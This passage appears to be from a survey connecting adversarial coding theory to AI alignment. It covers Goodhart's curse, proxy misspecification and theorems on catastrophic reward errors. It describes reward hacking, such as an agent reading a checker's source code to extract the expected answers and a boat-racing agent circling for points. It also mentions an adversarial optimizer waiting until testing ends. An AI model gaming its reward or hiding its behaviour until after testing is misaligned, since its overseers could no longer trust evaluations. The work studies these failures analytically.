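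Suppose that noise flips each bit of the adversary's copy with probability *q*. *Sufficiently Myopic Adversaries are Blind* (2016) shows that if *q* is greater than *p*, the capacity for bit flips is 1 − H(*p*), the same as if the adversary saw nothing. This is because many codewords are consistent with the adversary's copy, about 2^(*n*(*R* + H(*q*) − 1)) at rate *R*. With *p* = 0.11, *q* = 0.15 and a rate just under 0.5, a block of 1,000 bits leaves around 2^110 candidates. An attack that works against one of them is very unlikely to work against the codeword the sender transmitted. At lower rates the adversary might be able to identify the message, so the sender adds private randomness to keep the number of candidates large.

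Private randomness does not help against an omniscient adversary, who sees the codeword the sender picked, so recovering the random-noise rate against such an adversary requires something else.

### A secret between sender and receiver

One solution is for the sender and receiver to share randomness that the adversary does not know. The sender encodes the message with a code designed for random noise, shuffles the positions of the codeword using a secret permutation, and adds a secret random bit string. The receiver subtracts the string, undoes the shuffle and decodes as usual.

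Because of the random string, the transmission looks like a sequence of fair coin tosses, whatever the message and the permutation, so the adversary learns nothing about either from seeing it. The adversary may still flip any *pn* bits, but when the receiver undoes the permutation, those flips land in uniformly random positions. The errors that reach the decoder therefore behave like random noise, and the rate can approach 1 − H(*p*).

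The scheme needs both the secret random string and the secret shuffle. If the sender only added the string to a repetition code, the adversary would still know which positions hold copies of the same bit. If the sender only shuffled, the adversary could still recognize some codewords, because shuffling a string of all ones doesn't change it. The blog post *Myopic adversaries in the Gaussian channel* (2012) points out that shared randomness restores the random-noise rate on the binary channel but not on more general channels.

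### Settling for a short list

The receiver can also reach the random-noise rate without a secret by using list decoding, in which the decoder returns a few messages and succeeds if the correct one is among them.

Take a random code with rate 1 − H(*p*) − ε. For any particular received string, the expected number of codewords within *pn* flips is about 2^(−ε*n*). The chance that *L* + 1 codewords all lie that close is therefore at most about 2^(−ε*n*(*L* + 1)). There are 2^*n* strings the receiver might get, so the chance that any of them has more than *L* codewords nearby is at most about

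2^(*n*(1 − ε(*L* + 1))),

which approaches zero once *L* + 1 is greater than 1/ε. For a rate 0.01 below the random-noise capacity, a list of 100 messages is enough, however long the block is and wherever the adversary places the errors.

An omniscient adversary can therefore leave the receiver undecided among only a few messages. As a result, the sender and receiver need to share only a secret key of roughly log *n* bits. The sender uses the key to compute a short hash, or fingerprint, of the message and includes it in the transmission. The receiver then discards every message on the list that does not match the hash, so the capacity with shared randomness equals the capacity with list decoding.

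The sender could transmit the key using a negligible share of the block, but an adversary that knew where the key was could use all its flips there. *Sliding Window Adversarial Channels*, which appeared a few months after the survey, prevents this by making an oblivious adversary respect the limit *p* within every stretch of the block, where the stretches are long but much shorter than the block. If the adversary cannot imitate codewords within that limit, the sender can transmit the key at the end, and the capacity rises to the list-decoding value.

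### Feedback

Feedback lets the sender see each received bit before transmitting the next. Shannon showed that this does not raise the capacity of a channel with random noise. But Elwyn Berlekamp showed in the 1960s that noiseless feedback does help against an omniscient adversary who chooses which bits to flip. With it, the sender can communicate at a positive rate for any *p* below 1/3, compared with 1/4 without feedback.

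An example with three possible messages shows why the limit is 1/3. The bits received so far determine which bit the sender would transmit next for each message. The adversary delivers the bit that at least two of the three messages call for, so each step counts as an error for at most one message. Once a message has accumulated *n*/3 errors, the adversary ignores it. From then on, whenever the other two call for different bits, the adversary delivers the bit that counts as an error for the one with fewer errors so far. By the end, neither has more than *n*/3 errors, so the receiver cannot tell which of them the sender meant.

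Berlekamp and Zigangirov also showed that the capacity with feedback is 1 − H(*p*) until *p* reaches about 0.19, and then falls in a straight line to zero at 1/3. At *p* = 0.25 it is 0.174, close to the capacity of 0.189 under random noise.

### Adversaries with limited computing power

An omniscient adversary may have to search through an enormous number of codewords to find a damaging pattern of flips. Lipton suggested limiting the adversary to polynomial time, in which the number of computing steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the block length. The sender and receiver then need to share only a short seed, from which each generates the permutation and the random string. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, the adversary cannot tell the result from true randomness.

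In the 2010 paper, Guruswami and Smith removed the need to share anything in advance. The sender hides the seed inside the transmission, in small blocks at random places. An adversary with limited computing power cannot distinguish these blocks from the rest of the string, so it cannot single them out for attack. Their decoder returns a short list instead of a single message. A concession like this is unavoidable above *p* = 1/4, because the attack that needs only the current bit takes very little computation.

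Later work removed the need for a list when *p* is below 1/4. Shaltiel and Silbak (2020) considered adversaries who read the string once, in order, with a memory somewhat smaller than the block. Against them, the capacity is 1 − H(*p*) for every *p* below 1/4 and zero above it, so it drops abruptly from 0.189 at 1/4. These adversaries cannot use babble-and-push, presumably because they would need a record of what the receiver has got so far to find the codewords that are still possible.

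*Explicit Codes for Poly-Size Circuits and Functions that are Hard to Sample* (Shaltiel and Silbak, 2023) reached the same rate against adversaries who can see the whole string and perform any computation up to a fixed polynomial size. The proof depends on an unproven but widely used assumption about the difficulty of certain computations. The codes also require the sender and receiver to do more computing than the adversary can, and it is an open question whether other codes could avoid this.

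## In what sense does an optimizer choose errors?

The adversaries of coding theory place errors to make communication fail. When an AI system optimizes a flawed specification, the errors already exist. They come from the people who wrote the specification or the process that trained the reward model, and the system only searches for options with high scores. The search can still end at an error far more often than it would by chance, because any error that raises an option's score also makes that option more likely to be selected.

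### Selecting for value and error together

An option's score U is the sum of its true value V and an error D. A score can be high because V is high or because D is high, and the score alone is not enough to tell which. Picking the option with the highest U therefore selects for both high V and high D.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the risks of advanced AI, named this problem Goodhart's Curse. According to the entry *Goodhart's Curse* on Arbital, a reference site about AI alignment, a powerful agent that optimizes U neutrally "will implicitly seek out upward divergences of U from V". The entry compares the agent to a genie that has no wish to cheat anyone but looks for very large values of U, where U is unusually likely to exceed V.

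The name "Goodhart's curse" combines Goodhart's law with the optimizer's curse, a problem in decision analysis that generalizes the winner's curse in auctions. If an item is worth $10 to everyone and each bidder bids $10 plus a random error that averages zero, the highest bid usually contains an upward error, so the winner usually pays too much.

How much of a high score is error depends on how widely V and D vary. Suppose the two are independent and each follows a normal distribution around 0. An option with score *u* then has an expected true value of

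E[V | U = *u*] = *u* × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(D)).

If the true value V and the error D have equal variance, an option with a score of 3 has an expected true value of 1.5, and the other 1.5 is error. If the variance of D is ten times that of V, the expected true value is 3/11, or about 0.27, and error makes up more than 90% of the score.

Even then, a higher score means a higher expected value. With both variances equal to 1, the top-scoring option out of a thousand has an average score of 4.6 and an average value of 2.3. Out of a million, the average score is 6.9 and the average value is 3.4. More searching widens the gap between score and value but never lowers the expected value. Arbital credits this observation to Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on AI alignment.

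Arbital also gives an example in which searching does hurt. An agent can choose from ten actions. Five are worth $10 each, and the agent's estimates of them have a standard deviation of $2. The other five are worth −$20 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. All ten estimates are right on average. The action with the highest estimate is one of the bad five about 90% of the time, so taking it loses about $17 on average, while choosing at random loses only $5. The size of the error differs between options, and a search for high scores favours the options with the least reliable estimates.

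An agent that knew how unreliable each estimate was could discount the high ones. But the search would then favour options whose unreliability the agent had underestimated. Arbital makes a similar argument about an AI system that treats U as an estimate of some target T, which its designers hope is the same as V. Suppose the designers define T by reference to human brains. While the system knows little about brains, it is unsure what T requires, so it treats people's objections as evidence. Later it scans a brain, works out T exactly, and finds that T as defined calls for giving people heroin. Shouts of "stop" are no longer evidence about T. The system's uncertainty had kept it from acting on the designers' mistaken definition, which learning more about brains did not correct.

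Arbital acknowledges that nobody has convincingly written out the exact conditions for the curse, but its example of a system that maximizes smiles as a proxy for happiness offers a hint. Making people truly happy would produce more smiles than usual, but making tiny molecular smiley faces would produce vastly more smiles and have almost no value. The proxy U is therefore above average where the true value V is highest, while V is close to zero where U is highest. Other researchers look for the conditions in how often extreme values occur. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), Goodhart effects stay benign if extreme true values are more common than extreme errors, and can become harmful if they are rarer.

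### Four variants of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that can separate a proxy from the goal behind it. The simplest, regressional Goodhart, occurs whenever the proxy is inexact, because selecting for the proxy also selects for its noise. The example with normal distributions illustrates this.

In extremal Goodhart, optimization pushes the world into conditions where the relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. An instrument that reads too low in winds above its design limit is a poor guide to storm damage, even if its readings matched the damage well in ordinary weather. Simplified formulas can fail in the same way when terms too small to notice in the original data become large.

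Causal Goodhart occurs when someone acts on the proxy in a way that breaks its link to the goal. A teacher who alters test scores raises the measure without teaching students anything. Using a model of wind speeds to site windmills can cause the same problem, since enough windmills in one area will slow the wind.

Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with different goals. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the possibly untrue story that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to kill.

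They also give a small model that involves no payment. A regulator selects states of the world by a metric M = G + X, where G is the regulator's goal and X is the metric's error. An agent with a different goal, A, knows this and acts first, keeping states in which the product A × X is large. In those states A and X are either both strongly positive or both strongly negative. The regulator then selects for high M, which favours positive X, so most of the remaining states suit the agent.

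Only the adversarial variant requires an opponent. The other three can make a proxy fail even when a single decision-maker acts in good faith.

*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) uses "adversarial" more loosely, for any optimizer that actively exploits the gap between the proxy and the true objective, and describes the training signal itself as the adversary. In one of its examples, an agent reads the source code of the program checking its work and extracts the expected answers. Gao and colleagues reserved the term for policies that actively manipulate the proxy. They did not expect their experiments to capture such manipulation, because their models were not capable enough, and warned that their results might not extend to models that could do this.

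*Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Garrabrant, argues that even a neutral search can produce adversaries once its optimization is powerful enough. The variants of Goodhart's law appear roughly in the order regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial as optimization gets stronger. The adversarial variant is the hardest to detect early, partly because an adversary has a reason to wait until testing is over.

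### An adversary and an optimizer compared

The table compares an adversary on a channel with a neutral optimizer.

| | Adversary on a channel | Optimizer of a flawed proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the errors | The adversary | Whoever wrote the specification or trained the reward model |
| Order of moves | The adversary acts after learning the code, and the receiver then decodes | The optimizer acts after the errors are in place, and its choice stands |
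| Knowledge | The code, and none, some or all of the transmitted string | The score of each option it considers, but not how much of the score is error |
| Limit | The number of errors | The number of options it can search, or its distance from the base distribution |
| Aim | To make decoding fail | To get a high score |

Choosing last gives the optimizer much of an adversary's power. An oblivious adversary does no more damage to the best codes than random noise does, because its errors are unrelated to the transmitted string. A proxy's errors may also be set without regard to the optimizer's choice, but the optimizer chooses after they are set, so its choice can depend on them. It does not need to know where the errors are, because overrated options have high scores and it selects for high scores.

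An optimizer is less dangerous than an adversary because it aims for a high proxy score rather than for damage. An adversary puts every error where it does harm, but many of the errors in a proxy don't matter to an optimizer, such as a score that is too low for a plan that is already bad. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) describes the best-known harmful kind, in which an output of low true value gets a higher proxy score than the best output. It also describes a subtler kind, in which gradual training can stall near a bad output if that output's proxy score is above the policy's initial average but below the best output's score, even though the proxy ranks the two correctly.

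An optimizer also resembles the receiver, since both choose the option with the highest score even though errors may have distorted the scores. A nearest-codeword decoder scores each codeword by its agreement with the received string. Below capacity, choosing the highest score works under random noise because the number of wrong codewords multiplied by the chance that a given one outscores the right one is tiny. For an optimizer, the corresponding product is the number of options multiplied by the chance that an error lifts a given option above the best correctly scored one. Nothing in the design of a typical specification keeps that product small.

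### A million plans

Suppose an AI system has to choose among a million plans whose true values are spread evenly between 0 and 0.9. The proxy gives 99% of the plans their true value and the other 10,000 a random number between 0 and 1.

The proxy gives exactly the right score to 99% of randomly drawn plans. Averaged over all plans, the gap between score and value is about 0.003. The errors would hardly affect someone who chose plans at random.

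Now suppose the system chooses the plan with the highest score. Correct scores never exceed 0.9, but about 1,000 of the wrong ones do, so the thousand or so highest-scoring plans all have wrong scores. The top score is about 0.9999 and is unrelated to the plan's true value. The chosen plan is therefore worth 0.45 on average, the same as a plan drawn at random. A system that drew ten plans at random and took the one with the highest score would get a plan worth about 0.81 on average.

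Finally, suppose an enemy who knows the true values chooses the errors. The enemy only has to give the worst plan a score of 1. The system then picks that plan, which is worth practically nothing, although the other 999,999 scores are correct.

The table adds two intermediate cases.

| Who places the errors | Number of wrong scores | Chance that the top plan's score is wrong | Average true value of the top plan |
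|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 1 | 10% | 0.86 |
| Chance | 22 | 90% | 0.49 |
| Chance | 10,000 | Almost 100% | 0.45 |
| An enemy | 1 | 100% | 0 |

It takes more random errors than errors chosen by an enemy to mislead the search, but 22 in a million are usually enough. However many random errors there are, the search on average finds a plan no worse than one picked at random, whereas an enemy can make it choose the worst plan.

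These results depend on the wrong scores being able to exceed every true value. If the wrong scores were random numbers between 0 and 0.9, the proxy would still be 99% accurate, but the top plan's score would be wrong only 1% of the time, and the plan would be worth about 0.90 on average. A random check of 1,000 plans under the original proxy would typically find only one wrong score above 0.9, so the check could easily miss the difference between the two proxies.

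The example also assumes that the wrong scores are unrelated to true value. A real proxy might mostly overrate plans that are nearly good, which would make the outcome better than a random plan. It might instead make its largest errors on bad plans, as in the example of the agent with ten actions, which would make the outcome worse than a random plan.

### The objection that there is no adversary

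John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Goodhart Game*, argued that it is misleading to compare Goodhart's law to adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker designs to fool a model. When an AI system optimizes something, no attacker is looking for the input on which it does worst. The system chooses its own input and may do badly on it, but only in the sense that every model makes some errors.

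John_Maxwell also argued that it is unreasonable to require a system to resist attackers. Suppose one model is 99% accurate and another, whose errors are unrelated, is 99.9% accurate. When they disagree, the first model is wrong about ten times out of eleven, so anyone with the second model can find mistakes in the first. Only a perfectly accurate model would have no mistakes to find. In the usual attack, someone has in effect inspected the system's model and given it only two options, one of them chosen to deceive it. An optimizer normally has many more options, and can sometimes pick one that people have already judged to be good.

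Pope (2023), in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, similarly denied that deep learning is analogous to computer security. A secure program has to withstand people trying to break it, and Pope argued that a model in training faces no comparable adversary.

The million plans support part of this objection, since the enemy's single error did more damage than 10,000 random ones. They also support the advice to stay with options that people have judged. If people checked 1,000 plans, the best of them would be worth about 0.90. But as John_Maxwell acknowledges, this is not always feasible, because the best behaviour in a set of examples may suit only the circumstances in which it occurred. Treating the problem as ordinary error is also misleading, because a search can turn a 1% error rate into almost certain failure.

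Garrabrant's post *Optimization Amplifies* argues that any optimization, adversarial or not, amplifies small probabilities. For example, a draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 exceeds 4 about 0.003% of the time, but the largest of a million draws almost always does.

Strong optimization can also magnify the effect of a small error in the target. In another of Garrabrant's examples, the task is to pick the number farthest from 0.499 in a set of random numbers between 0 and 1. With ten numbers, the choice is about equally likely to be near 0 or near 1, and changing 0.499 to 0.501 makes little difference. With a million numbers, the choice is almost certainly near 1 if the target is 0.499 and near 0 if it is 0.501.

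*Where does adversarial pressure come from* suggests instead that a situation is adversarial if one would want the AI system to be less capable. The example of the million plans is adversarial by this test, because searching ten plans gave a better result than searching all of them. The post also argues that any system built to find out what is true will expose false safety assumptions, even if it is not an agent. This seems too strong, since discovering that an assumption is false does no damage unless something also acts on the discovery. Whether AI systems should search for plans that a grader rates highly is also disputed. The sceptic in the post's opening exchange with an AI pessimist agrees, however, that a misaligned superintelligence would game its specification.

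How likely a system is to exploit errors in a score depends largely on whether it optimizes that score. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (FAR AI, 2023) discusses helper models that developers use to train or check a more powerful system. The system is more likely to exploit a helper if it is trained on the helper's output or understands its own situation, and less likely if its goal is largely independent of the helper. In the example, a second proxy with its own random errors in 1% of scores would be right about the top plan 99% of the time, provided it had played no part in choosing that plan.

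### How bad is an unrelated outcome?

When random errors mislead the search, the chosen plan is unrelated to what people want. In the example, such a plan still gives half the value of the best plan, but in other settings it could be a disaster. Theorems about flawed proxies often compare an outcome with the best possible one, and sometimes with the worst. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, find neither comparison suitable for judging catastrophes. An outcome can fall short of the best and still be good. The worst outcome is what a capable and malicious agent would bring about, whereas alignment research is mainly concerned with an agent that pursues the wrong goal and causes a catastrophe as a by-product. They compare such a catastrophe to people cutting down a rainforest, which is terrible for the animals but arguably much better for them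 than deliberate torture.

Marklund and colleagues propose two other reference points. The baseline value is what people can expect if they deploy no agent. The orthogonal value is the expected value of a trajectory, meaning a sequence of states of the world, that is unrelated to people's preferences. Formally, the trajectory is independent of those preferences and comes from the simplest probability distribution, the one that the shortest computer program can describe. An agent's performance is η-catastrophic, for η between 0 and 1, if

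performance ≤ η × orthogonal value + (1 − η) × baseline value.

At η = 0, this includes any agent that does no better than having no agent, such as a robot that only knocks over a vase. At η = 1, the agent has undone all the ways the world had come to suit people.

The first example is a 48 by 48 grid with rewards near one square, penalties near another, and a discount of 10% per step. Past human activity has brought the state of the world close to the good square, and without an agent it keeps getting closer. The baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the present position and 3.7 from expected improvement. The orthogonal value is 0, because rewards and penalties cancel out on average for a trajectory chosen without regard to where the two squares are. Staying on the bad square would be worth about −10. Performance of 3.9 or less is 0.5-catastrophic.

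The second example is the computer game *Minecraft*, in which players build with blocks. The designer wants a beautiful city and has a phobia of spiders, so the worst outcome would be a city of buildings shaped like giant spiders. If every block were random, the result would almost certainly contain neither a beautiful city nor spider buildings. Marklund and colleagues argue that any distribution as simple as this one would have a similar result, since a short program is too short to describe either city. Losing the beautiful city would be a catastrophe for the designer, but far better than getting the spider city. The counterpart on a channel is a line that flips half of all bits. An adversary can do something more specific, such as making the receiver accept a particular wrong message.

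The argument about *Minecraft* is informal, and which distribution is simplest depends on the programming language. The definition provides a standard for comparison but does not predict what a misaligned agent would do. Marklund and colleagues first defined the second reference value as the result of a highly competent agent pursuing an unrelated goal, but dropped that version because it relied on assumptions about what such an agent would achieve.

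An agent that optimizes a flawed specification could end up above or below the orthogonal value, because its goal is related to what people want. That relation usually helps, but it also makes some worse outcomes possible. For example, a specification that described the designer's preferences in detail but reversed the sign on spiders would contain the information needed to build the city the designer would hate most.

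## How far can a specification with few errors lead an optimizer astray?

Among the million plans, a single wrong score led to the worst outcome if an enemy chose which plan received it. Several theorems generalize that case. Each covers every proxy, including the most harmful one, that meets some standard, such as agreeing with true value on almost every state of the world. Hamming's model likewise covers every pattern of flips that meets its standard.

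### One wrong state is enough

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) models researchers who train an agent and deploy it if its values are close enough to people's. In the simplest version, the world has finitely many states, and people's values V and the agent's values U each give every state a number from 0 to 1 on a shared scale. The researchers deploy the agent if U differs from V on at most a fraction ε of the states.

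Once deployed, the agent shifts probability towards states with high U. It can do this by the same reweighting that solves training with a KL penalty, with its optimizing power *k* in place of 1/β. As *k* grows without limit, all the probability ends up where U is highest. Cross and colleagues call a proxy catastrophic if true value then falls to that of the worst state, whatever the starting probabilities and the method of optimization. Such an outcome is far worse than one of orthogonal value.

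They proved that if no state has a true value of 1 and the states are not all equally good, a catastrophic proxy can pass exactly when

ε ≥ 1 / (number of states).

If ε is any smaller, U must equal V everywhere. If ε is at least that large, the proxy can give the worst state a score of 1 and every other state its true value, and the agent will go to the worst state. The proof requires every true value to be below 1, so that the worst state's false score is the highest.

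Their example is a railway junction where two trains arrive and the agent sets two switches. People want both trains to go straight on. Sending one train round a turn slows it down, and sending both round makes them crash.

| Switches | True value | Score under a catastrophic proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Both straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn | 0 | 1 |

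The proxy is wrong about one state in four, so it would pass a test that allows 25% disagreement. The number of states doubles with each added switch. Ten such junctions have 20 switches and 1,048,576 states, so a proxy can be catastrophic and still match people's judgments on more than 99.9999% of them. A test of 10,000 randomly chosen states would miss a single error 99% of the time. A computer could check all million states, but 100 switches would give about 10³⁰ states, too many to check.

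The condition is looser if some states are perfect, with a true value of 1. A proxy that overrates the worst state then only creates a tie, and the agent might still choose a perfect state. To guarantee disaster, the proxy must also underrate every perfect state. If V takes at least three different values, a catastrophic proxy can pass the test exactly when ε is at least the number of perfect states plus one, divided by the total number of states. A less accurate test is therefore enough to rule out guaranteed disaster when people would be fully satisfied with many of the states. It doesn't rule out a tie between a perfect state and a terrible one, and some optimization methods would then choose the terrible one.

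### Spikes too narrow for a test to find

The real world has continuous quantities, and a test would normally allow small differences between U and V. In Cross and colleagues' second version, a state is a point in an *n*-dimensional cube, which could represent the positions of a fixed number of atoms in a box. U and V are continuous, and each reaches both 0 and 1 somewhere. The proxy U passes if, at a randomly sampled state, the probability that it differs from V by more than a tolerance τ is less than ε. The states can be sampled from any probability density.

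In this version, a catastrophic proxy can pass however small τ and ε are and whatever people value. We can construct one by trimming the extremes of V by less than τ, so that every value lies strictly between 0 and 1, and then adding two narrow spikes. One rises to 1 at the worst state, and the other falls to 0 somewhere else, so the proxy still covers the whole scale. If the spikes are thin enough, the chance that a random sample lands in either one is below ε. The worst state is the only state with a score of 1, so strong optimization ends there.

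The proof puts no limit on how steep the proxy can be. If the score could change by at most 10 per unit of distance, a spike from 0 to 1 would have a radius of at least 0.1. On a line from 0 to 1, such a spike could cover a fifth of the states, and a random test would soon find it. But in a cube with 20 dimensions, a ball of radius 0.1 fills only about 3 × 10⁻²² of the volume, so requiring a smooth proxy does little to help a random test when the world has many dimensions.

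Testing the worst state directly doesn't help much either. If every test sampled that state, the proxy could not be wrong about it. But Cross and colleagues point out that the proxy could still lead the agent to a state almost as bad, such as one right beside it.

### Leaving something out, or weighing it wrongly

Measuring only some of what people care about is a more familiar mistake than putting a spike at the worst possible state. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied this mistake in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, using a model in which the world has *L* attributes, such as the quality or variety of what a website shows. People always prefer more of each attribute, but a resource limit stops all of them from increasing together. The proxy increases with each attribute it includes, but leaves out at least one.

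Their first theorem is that if the optimization settles at some state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there. Otherwise the agent could reduce an omitted attribute a little and use the freed resources to raise one that the objective includes. The agent reduces the omitted attributes only because they use resources and add nothing to its score.

One of their examples is a system that recommends content. The designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and the community's well-being, and true value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four can add up to at most 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy because these are easier to measure. Suppose these two start at 3 each and the omitted ones at 6.4 each, for a total of 18.8. As the system shifts resources to the measured attributes, the total rises to its maximum of 20,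 when all four equal 5. It then falls to 14.1, when the omitted attributes reach zero, so someone who checked only the early results would conclude that the proxy worked.

A fall from 20 to 14.1 is not catastrophic, but the second theorem gives the condition under which the loss can be arbitrarily large. For every level of true value, the set of states that are at least that good and within the resource limit must be compact, which here means that no attribute can rise or fall forever within the set. Then, for any proxy that omits an attribute and any chosen level of true value, optimization ends below that level if the omitted attribute can fall far enough.

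Among the states whose true value is at least the chosen level, one has the highest proxy score. Starting from that state, reducing an attribute that the proxy omits frees resources to reach a higher score. The new state scores higher than any state in that group, so its true value must be below the chosen level.

The condition usually holds when extra units of an attribute become less valuable, or take more resources to produce, as the attribute grows. It fails if people would always accept one more unit of revenue for one less unit of diversity and the resource limit always allows that exchange, because moving everything into revenue would then do no harm. The theorem also requires that an omitted attribute can get very bad. If its minimum is zero, as in the example, the loss stops growing once the attribute reaches zero.

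According to Cross and colleagues, Neth (2026) considered this result insightful in *Against Proxy Optimization* but objected that it covers only what he calls subset proxies, which leave out some of the attributes people care about. A proxy may instead respond to everything people care about, but in a simpler way than they do. This seems a fair description of a reward model trained on people's comparisons, which is not built from a list of attributes with some left out.

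Cross and colleagues' third version covers some of these proxies. U and V both increase with every attribute and can differ only in how they trade one off against another. Suppose the range of possible attribute values is bounded. Then optimizing some proxy of this kind will push true value down to η or below exactly when true value is that low somewhere on the Pareto frontier, the set of states in which no attribute can increase without another decreasing. For any frontier point, one can draw a surface of equal proxy value that touches the possible states only there, so some proxy is higher at that point than at any other possible state.

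They describe an agent that runs a restaurant and cares about both customer satisfaction and the number of meals. Suppose the two, *a* and *b*, can take any values of at least 0 with *a*² + *b*² at most 1, and that true value is 2*a* + *b*. The best possible value is 2.24. A proxy that reverses the weights, *a* + 2*b*, leads to a value of 1.79, a fairly modest loss. The worst proxy leads to the end of the frontier, where the restaurant serves as many meals as it can, satisfaction is zero, and the value is 1. No proxy of this kind can lead to a lower value, although a closed restaurant would be worth 0. Including every attribute therefore gives some protection. A proxy could drive true value to its absolute minimum only if the worst state were itself on the frontier, which Cross and colleagues consider possible but not very natural.

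### Rewards that the agent knows may be wrong

So far the agent has simply optimized its proxy. It might do better if it treated the proxy as evidence about what people want and allowed for mistakes. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) considers such an agent. In reinforcement learning, an agent observes a reward in each state and learns to act in ways that get more of it, but here the observed reward can differ from the true one. In one example, an agent in a boat-racing game kept circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets, earning a high score but losing every race.

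Everitt and colleagues measured regret, which is how much less true reward the agent gets than an agent that knows the truth from the start. They proved that if rewards can be corrupted in any way, the worst-case regret of any agent is at least half that of the worst possible agent. The proof pairs every world with a mirror world in which each true reward *r*, between 0 and 1, becomes 1 − *r*, and the corruption changes so that the agent observes exactly the same thing in both. The agent therefore behaves the same in both, and its true rewards in the two worlds add up to exactly one per step, so the better it does in one, the worse it does in the other.

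This theorem allows observed rewards to have no connection at all with true ones. A second theorem is more informative, because it limits how many states can have corrupt rewards. It also makes the world easy. The agent can reach every state and stay in any of them, and good states are plentiful, with at least half of the risky ones having a true reward of 1/2 or more. Two kinds of agent still do almost as badly as possible. One maximizes observed reward. The other uses Bayesian reasoning to maximize the true reward it expects. With *n* risky states, their long-run regret per step in the worst case is

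1 − 1/*n*,

or 0.999 with a thousand states, of which only two need be corrupt.

The Bayesian agent explores every state, then stays in the one that looks best given its observations. It fails because another possible world would produce the same observations, and in that world the chosen state has the lowest true reward while the state that looked worst has a reward of 1. The agent learns about a state's reward only by being in that state, so it can't tell the two worlds apart, and its willingness to doubt a reward is of little use without other evidence.

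Everitt and colleagues then let the agent learn about a state's reward from other places, for example through stories or from people's careful evaluations in the laboratory. If at most *q* places give false reports, and the agent can observe each state's reward from more than 2*q* places, a majority vote always gives the right answer. A single place known to give true reports is also enough. Codewords have to differ in more than 2*pn* positions for the same reason, because the errors must always be in the minority. In ordinary reinforcement learning the agent can observe each state's reward from only one place, so the condition fails as soon as *q* is 1. The result assumes that whether a report is false depends on where the agent is, and not on which state the report is about. If people were wrong about some outcome wherever they were, the majority vote would be wrong too.

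They also considered an agent that optimizes less precisely. A quantilizing agent visits every state, then picks one at random from all those with an observed reward above a threshold. In the easy worlds just described, with the threshold set to suit the share *c* of corrupt states, its long-run regret is at most

1 − (1 − √*c*)².

If 0.1% of states are corrupt, the bound is about 0.06, compared with almost 1 for the two other agents. The bound relies on good states being common. If only a few states had high true rewards, corrupt states could make up most of the states above the threshold.

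Everitt and colleagues say that randomizing would achieve nothing if the corrupt states were randomly distributed, because the agent's favourite state would then be unlikely to be corrupt. That is true only if corruption doesn't make a state the favourite. Among the million plans, corruption did make a plan the favourite, and choosing at random from all plans that scored 0.8 or more would have given about 0.84 on average instead of 0.45.

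### How many bits a safe objective needs

The results so far limit how often a proxy is wrong. Another approach is to limit how much information the proxy contains about people's preferences. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, asked how many bits a designer has to supply before a very capable agent can safely optimize the resulting objective. They considered fixed objectives that depend only on outcomes, not on the actions that lead to them.

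The agent knows its environment and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. Marklund and colleagues compare its performance with two reference values. The contemporary value is the best average result a policy can achieve without information about the environment or people's preferences. For example, a robot with an untrained network falls over and does little harm. The primordial value is the best average result of competently optimizing an objective unrelated to what people want. It resembles the orthogonal value in their other paper, but involves an agent that is good at achieving its objective. They assume that the primordial value is near zero and well below the contemporary value, and count performance as catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold *t* between the two.

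Let *v* be the primordial value and *s* its standard deviation. Let *a* be the attainability of the easiest outcome, meaning the chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring it about. The theorem is that if the agent's average performance reaches *t*, the information the proxy contains about true rewards is at least

(1/*a*) × KL(*t* ‖ *v* + *s*/2),

where the KL divergence compares two coins that land heads with those probabilities.

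They explain the formula with a toy case. Each outcome is either safe or unsafe and, independently, either attainable or not. The outcomes are sorted at random into 1/*a* groups, and only one group is attainable. The designer doesn't know which group this will be, so the proxy has to rank a safe outcome at the top of every group. This takes a certain number of bits for each group, and the bits add up across groups.

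Suppose one outcome in a million is safe, and the designer wants the agent to reach a safe one at least half the time. An uninformed guess would succeed one time in a million, and raising that chance to one half takes about 9 bits per group. If each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, there are a million groups, so the proxy needs about 9 million bits. A person's choice between two answers carries at most one bit, so the 100,000 comparisons in Gao and colleagues' experiments could have supplied at most 100,000 bits.

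Marklund and colleagues apply this to a coding agent that runs the software for an energy grid. They suggest that specifying one outcome, a full record of future prompts, data and logs, might take terabytes, and that a plan for every contingency might need millions or billions of outcomes, which would be prohibitive. But a terabyte is the size of the whole record, and the theorem requires only enough bits to find some safe outcome. That number is small if safe outcomes are fairly common, and would reach terabytes only if they were almost unimaginably rare. Nobody has measured how rare or how attainable they are. The nine million bits in the toy case are about a megabyte, a tiny fraction of the text that language models learn from, although only the text that bears on people's preferences would count.

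The weakest point is the assumption that true rewards are independent across outcomes, which means that an agent that learns one blackout is bad learns nothing about a second blackout a minute later. A real reward model depends on generalizing from one case to similar ones. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this and prove a second version that groups outcomes into cells. Outcomes in the same cell have the same reward, and rewards are independent between cells. The formula stays the same, except that *a* becomes the chance that the agent can reach at least one outcome in a given cell.

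They argue that this changes little, because outcomes in the same cell are probably attainable in the same environments. That may hold for narrow cells, but a broad cell, such as all the futures in which the grid keeps working, could be attainable in most environments even if each exact future in it is not. If the easiest cell were attainable half the time, the toy case would need only 18 bits. So the bound can be anywhere from trivial to impossible to meet, depending on how well preferences generalize.

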